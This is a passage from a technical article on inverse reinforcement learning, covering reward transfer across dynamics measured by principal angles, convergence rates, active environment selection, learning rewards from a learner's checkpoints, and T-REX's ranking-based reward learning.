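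They measure the angle between the two environments' ambiguities instead of checking a yes-or-no rank condition. An environment's ambiguity is the set of reward changes that don't affect its expert's behavior, which are the potential shaping terms under its dynamics. These changes form a subspace, like a plane through the origin, and *principal angles* extend the angle between two planes to higher dimensions. The first principal angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect the expert's behavior in any environment. The second is zero when the environments share another such change, and small when they nearly do.

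The second angle is 42° for the alternating and original rooms and about 0.4° for the two nearly uncontrollable environments with β = 0.01.

Suppose both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss from using this reward under any dynamics is at most

ε̂ / (ησ · sin²(θ₂ / 2))

where θ₂ is the second principal angle, and η and σ depend on the environment and the form of the entropy bonus. If those constants were equal, the bound would be more than 10,000 times larger at 0.4° than at 42°.

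The constants make the bound very loose. With the usual entropy bonus, one factor is exp(2R / (τ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest reward and τ the temperature. For R = τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. The role of the angle is probably the more useful result.

They also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to dynamics close to those it was learned in, where "close" means that the largest principal angle is small.

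Their experiment used a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent one extra cell. One expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind. The researchers varied the probability of a push from 0.01 to 1 and gave the algorithm between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert. They then tested the learned reward in a south wind, and in still air with the actions shifted so that each moved the agent in a different direction.

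Stronger wind made the second angle larger, brought the learned reward closer to the true one, and reduced the loss in both test environments. This agrees with the theory, although even the smallest dataset was 20 times larger than AIRL's original 50 demonstrations.

### How quickly more demonstrations help

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that, with enough demonstrations, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. Earlier guarantees for this kind of IRL concerned how well the learned reward explains the expert, and they improved only in proportion to 1/√n.

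The squared error is approximately d/n for large n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of trajectories, if the dynamics are deterministic, the expert fits the model and the temperature is 1. For 10 features, the squared error is 0.2 with 50 trajectories and 0.05 with 200, so quadrupling the data halves the unsquared error. The paper also proves that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the same setting.

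The error counts each combination of weights according to how strongly it affects the expert's behaviour. Combinations that don't affect behaviour don't affect the error, and the main theorem assumes that there are none. The result therefore concerns how precisely an algorithm can estimate what the expert's behaviour reveals. It doesn't reduce the ambiguity in the alternating rooms, where a million trajectories are no more informative than one. The paper is purely theoretical, and its guarantees don't cover neural-network rewards.

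### Choosing where the expert should act

If demonstrations are expensive and the environment is easy to change, an algorithm can choose where to ask for the next one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method in two phases:

1. During a warm-up, the algorithm requests demonstrations from each available environment in turn and fits a reward to all of them.
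2. It then estimates, for each environment, how strongly the optimal policy there depends on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It requests the next demonstration from the environment where this dependence is greatest, refits the reward and repeats.

The researchers prove that after the warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. A second error can remain in environments outside this set, because behaviour there may depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

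Tests of the method used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each training set contained 10 different dynamics, and each algorithm received 100 expert trajectories. The experts followed the exact entropy-regularised optimal policy for a known reward. In some training sets, every pair of environments differed by a similar, large amount, while in others the differences were uneven.

The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 environments that were not in the training set, multiplied by 100. Lower is better.

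| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
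| RIME, one policy imitating experts in several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than a cloned policy, even though the researchers trained a new policy on the reward in every test environment. The usual argument for IRL therefore did not hold in this single-environment case.

In the evenly different sets, learning from each environment in turn instead of from just one cut the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and actively choosing the environments reduced it only a little further. RIME achieved most of that gain without a reward, reaching 4.91 with a single policy. In the unevenly different sets, RIME did no better than IRL in one environment, and active choice clearly beat taking turns. There, the active algorithm concentrated on environments that were either similar to many others or very unlike all of them.

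The warm-up is needed for the proof but slightly worsened the results. The researchers suggest that active choice may already cover the missing directions early on.

In a second experiment, the algorithm chose among 100 small mazes with three possible goals. Active choice without a warm-up reached the same loss with 20 trajectories as taking turns did with 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert wanders at random there, which reveals that the ordinary squares all have the same reward. The alternating rooms were informative for the same reason, since the expert's choices show what it is indifferent to when it can't get the rewards it prefers.

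RL-trained experts suit this approach because researchers can train a new expert whenever they change the simulator. But these experiments used tables of states and exact calculations, and the researchers leave neural-network rewards to future work. The method must also solve an RL problem in every selected environment each time it refits the reward, which would be slow for simulated robots.

### Watching an agent learn

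A training run also produces worse policies on the way to the expert, and a researcher can save these checkpoints at almost no extra cost. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) proposed inferring a reward from them in *Learning from a Learner*. They assume that the agent improves its policy in a known way, where each new policy π₂ chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q/α). Here Q is the soft Q-value under the previous policy π₁, and α is the temperature. Rearranging this gives the reward:

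r(s, a) = α log π₂(a | s) + αγ · E[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) at s'] + f(s) − γ · E[f(s')]

The KL divergence here measures how much the policy changed at the next state. The function f is unknown.

The formula doesn't require either policy to be good, so an observer can infer a reward from a learner that never masters the task. Jacq and colleagues report that an observer trained on the inferred reward could outperform the agent it had watched, in both small discrete tasks and continuous ones.

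The last two terms of the formula are potential shaping, which doesn't change any of the improvement steps. Luo and colleagues' claim that this method can determine the true reward from a learning agent's trajectories is therefore too strong, unless something else restricts the reward.

In the original two rooms, a learner that starts by pressing each button half the time presses right 71% of the time after one improvement, whether B is worth 1 or pressing right is worth 0.9. Watching the whole learning process doesn't distinguish these rewards, but watching one expert in the alternating rooms would. A learner does add coverage, because its early policies visit states that a good expert avoids. Those are also the states where discriminators tend to forget what they learned.

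### Ranking good and bad demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) used checkpoints more simply. Its method, T-REX, needs only a ranking of the demonstrations, not a model of how the agent improves.

They trained PPO agents on the true reward of simulated robot tasks and Atari games, saved checkpoints during training, and recorded trajectories from them. They ranked the trajectories and trained a reward network to predict the order. If the network gives trajectories i and j total rewards R_i and R_j, the model's probability that j is better is

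exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

For example, total rewards of 1 and 3 give an 88% probability that the second trajectory is better. Training adjusts the network to make the observed ranking as likely as possible. The researchers then freeze the reward and train a new policy on it.

The learned returns generally rose with the true ones, including on trajectories better than any in the training data. New policies often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. An ordinary imitation method can't be expected to do this, because it is trained to match the demonstrator.

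These T-REX scores are stronger evidence about the reward than the return of a GAIL or AIRL generator policy. T-REX finishes learning the reward before any policy trains on it, so every reported score comes from a retraining test in the original environment. The agreement between learned and true returns is weaker evidence, because episode length could explain some of it, as with IQ-Learn on Hopper.

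Rankings can also distinguish between rewards that an expert's choices cannot tell apart. In the alternating rooms with a true reward of 0.5 in A, someone comparing one step in each room would prefer A, while the altered reward is higher in B. T-REX gets a noisier version of this information because it ranks whole trajectories and applies the same order to short clips from them.

However, the ranking usually comes from the true return, so T-REX receives information about the hidden reward that the standard protocol withholds. Brown and colleagues also tried ranking the demonstrations by when they occurred in training, which requires no access to the reward, only an agent that mostly improves over time.
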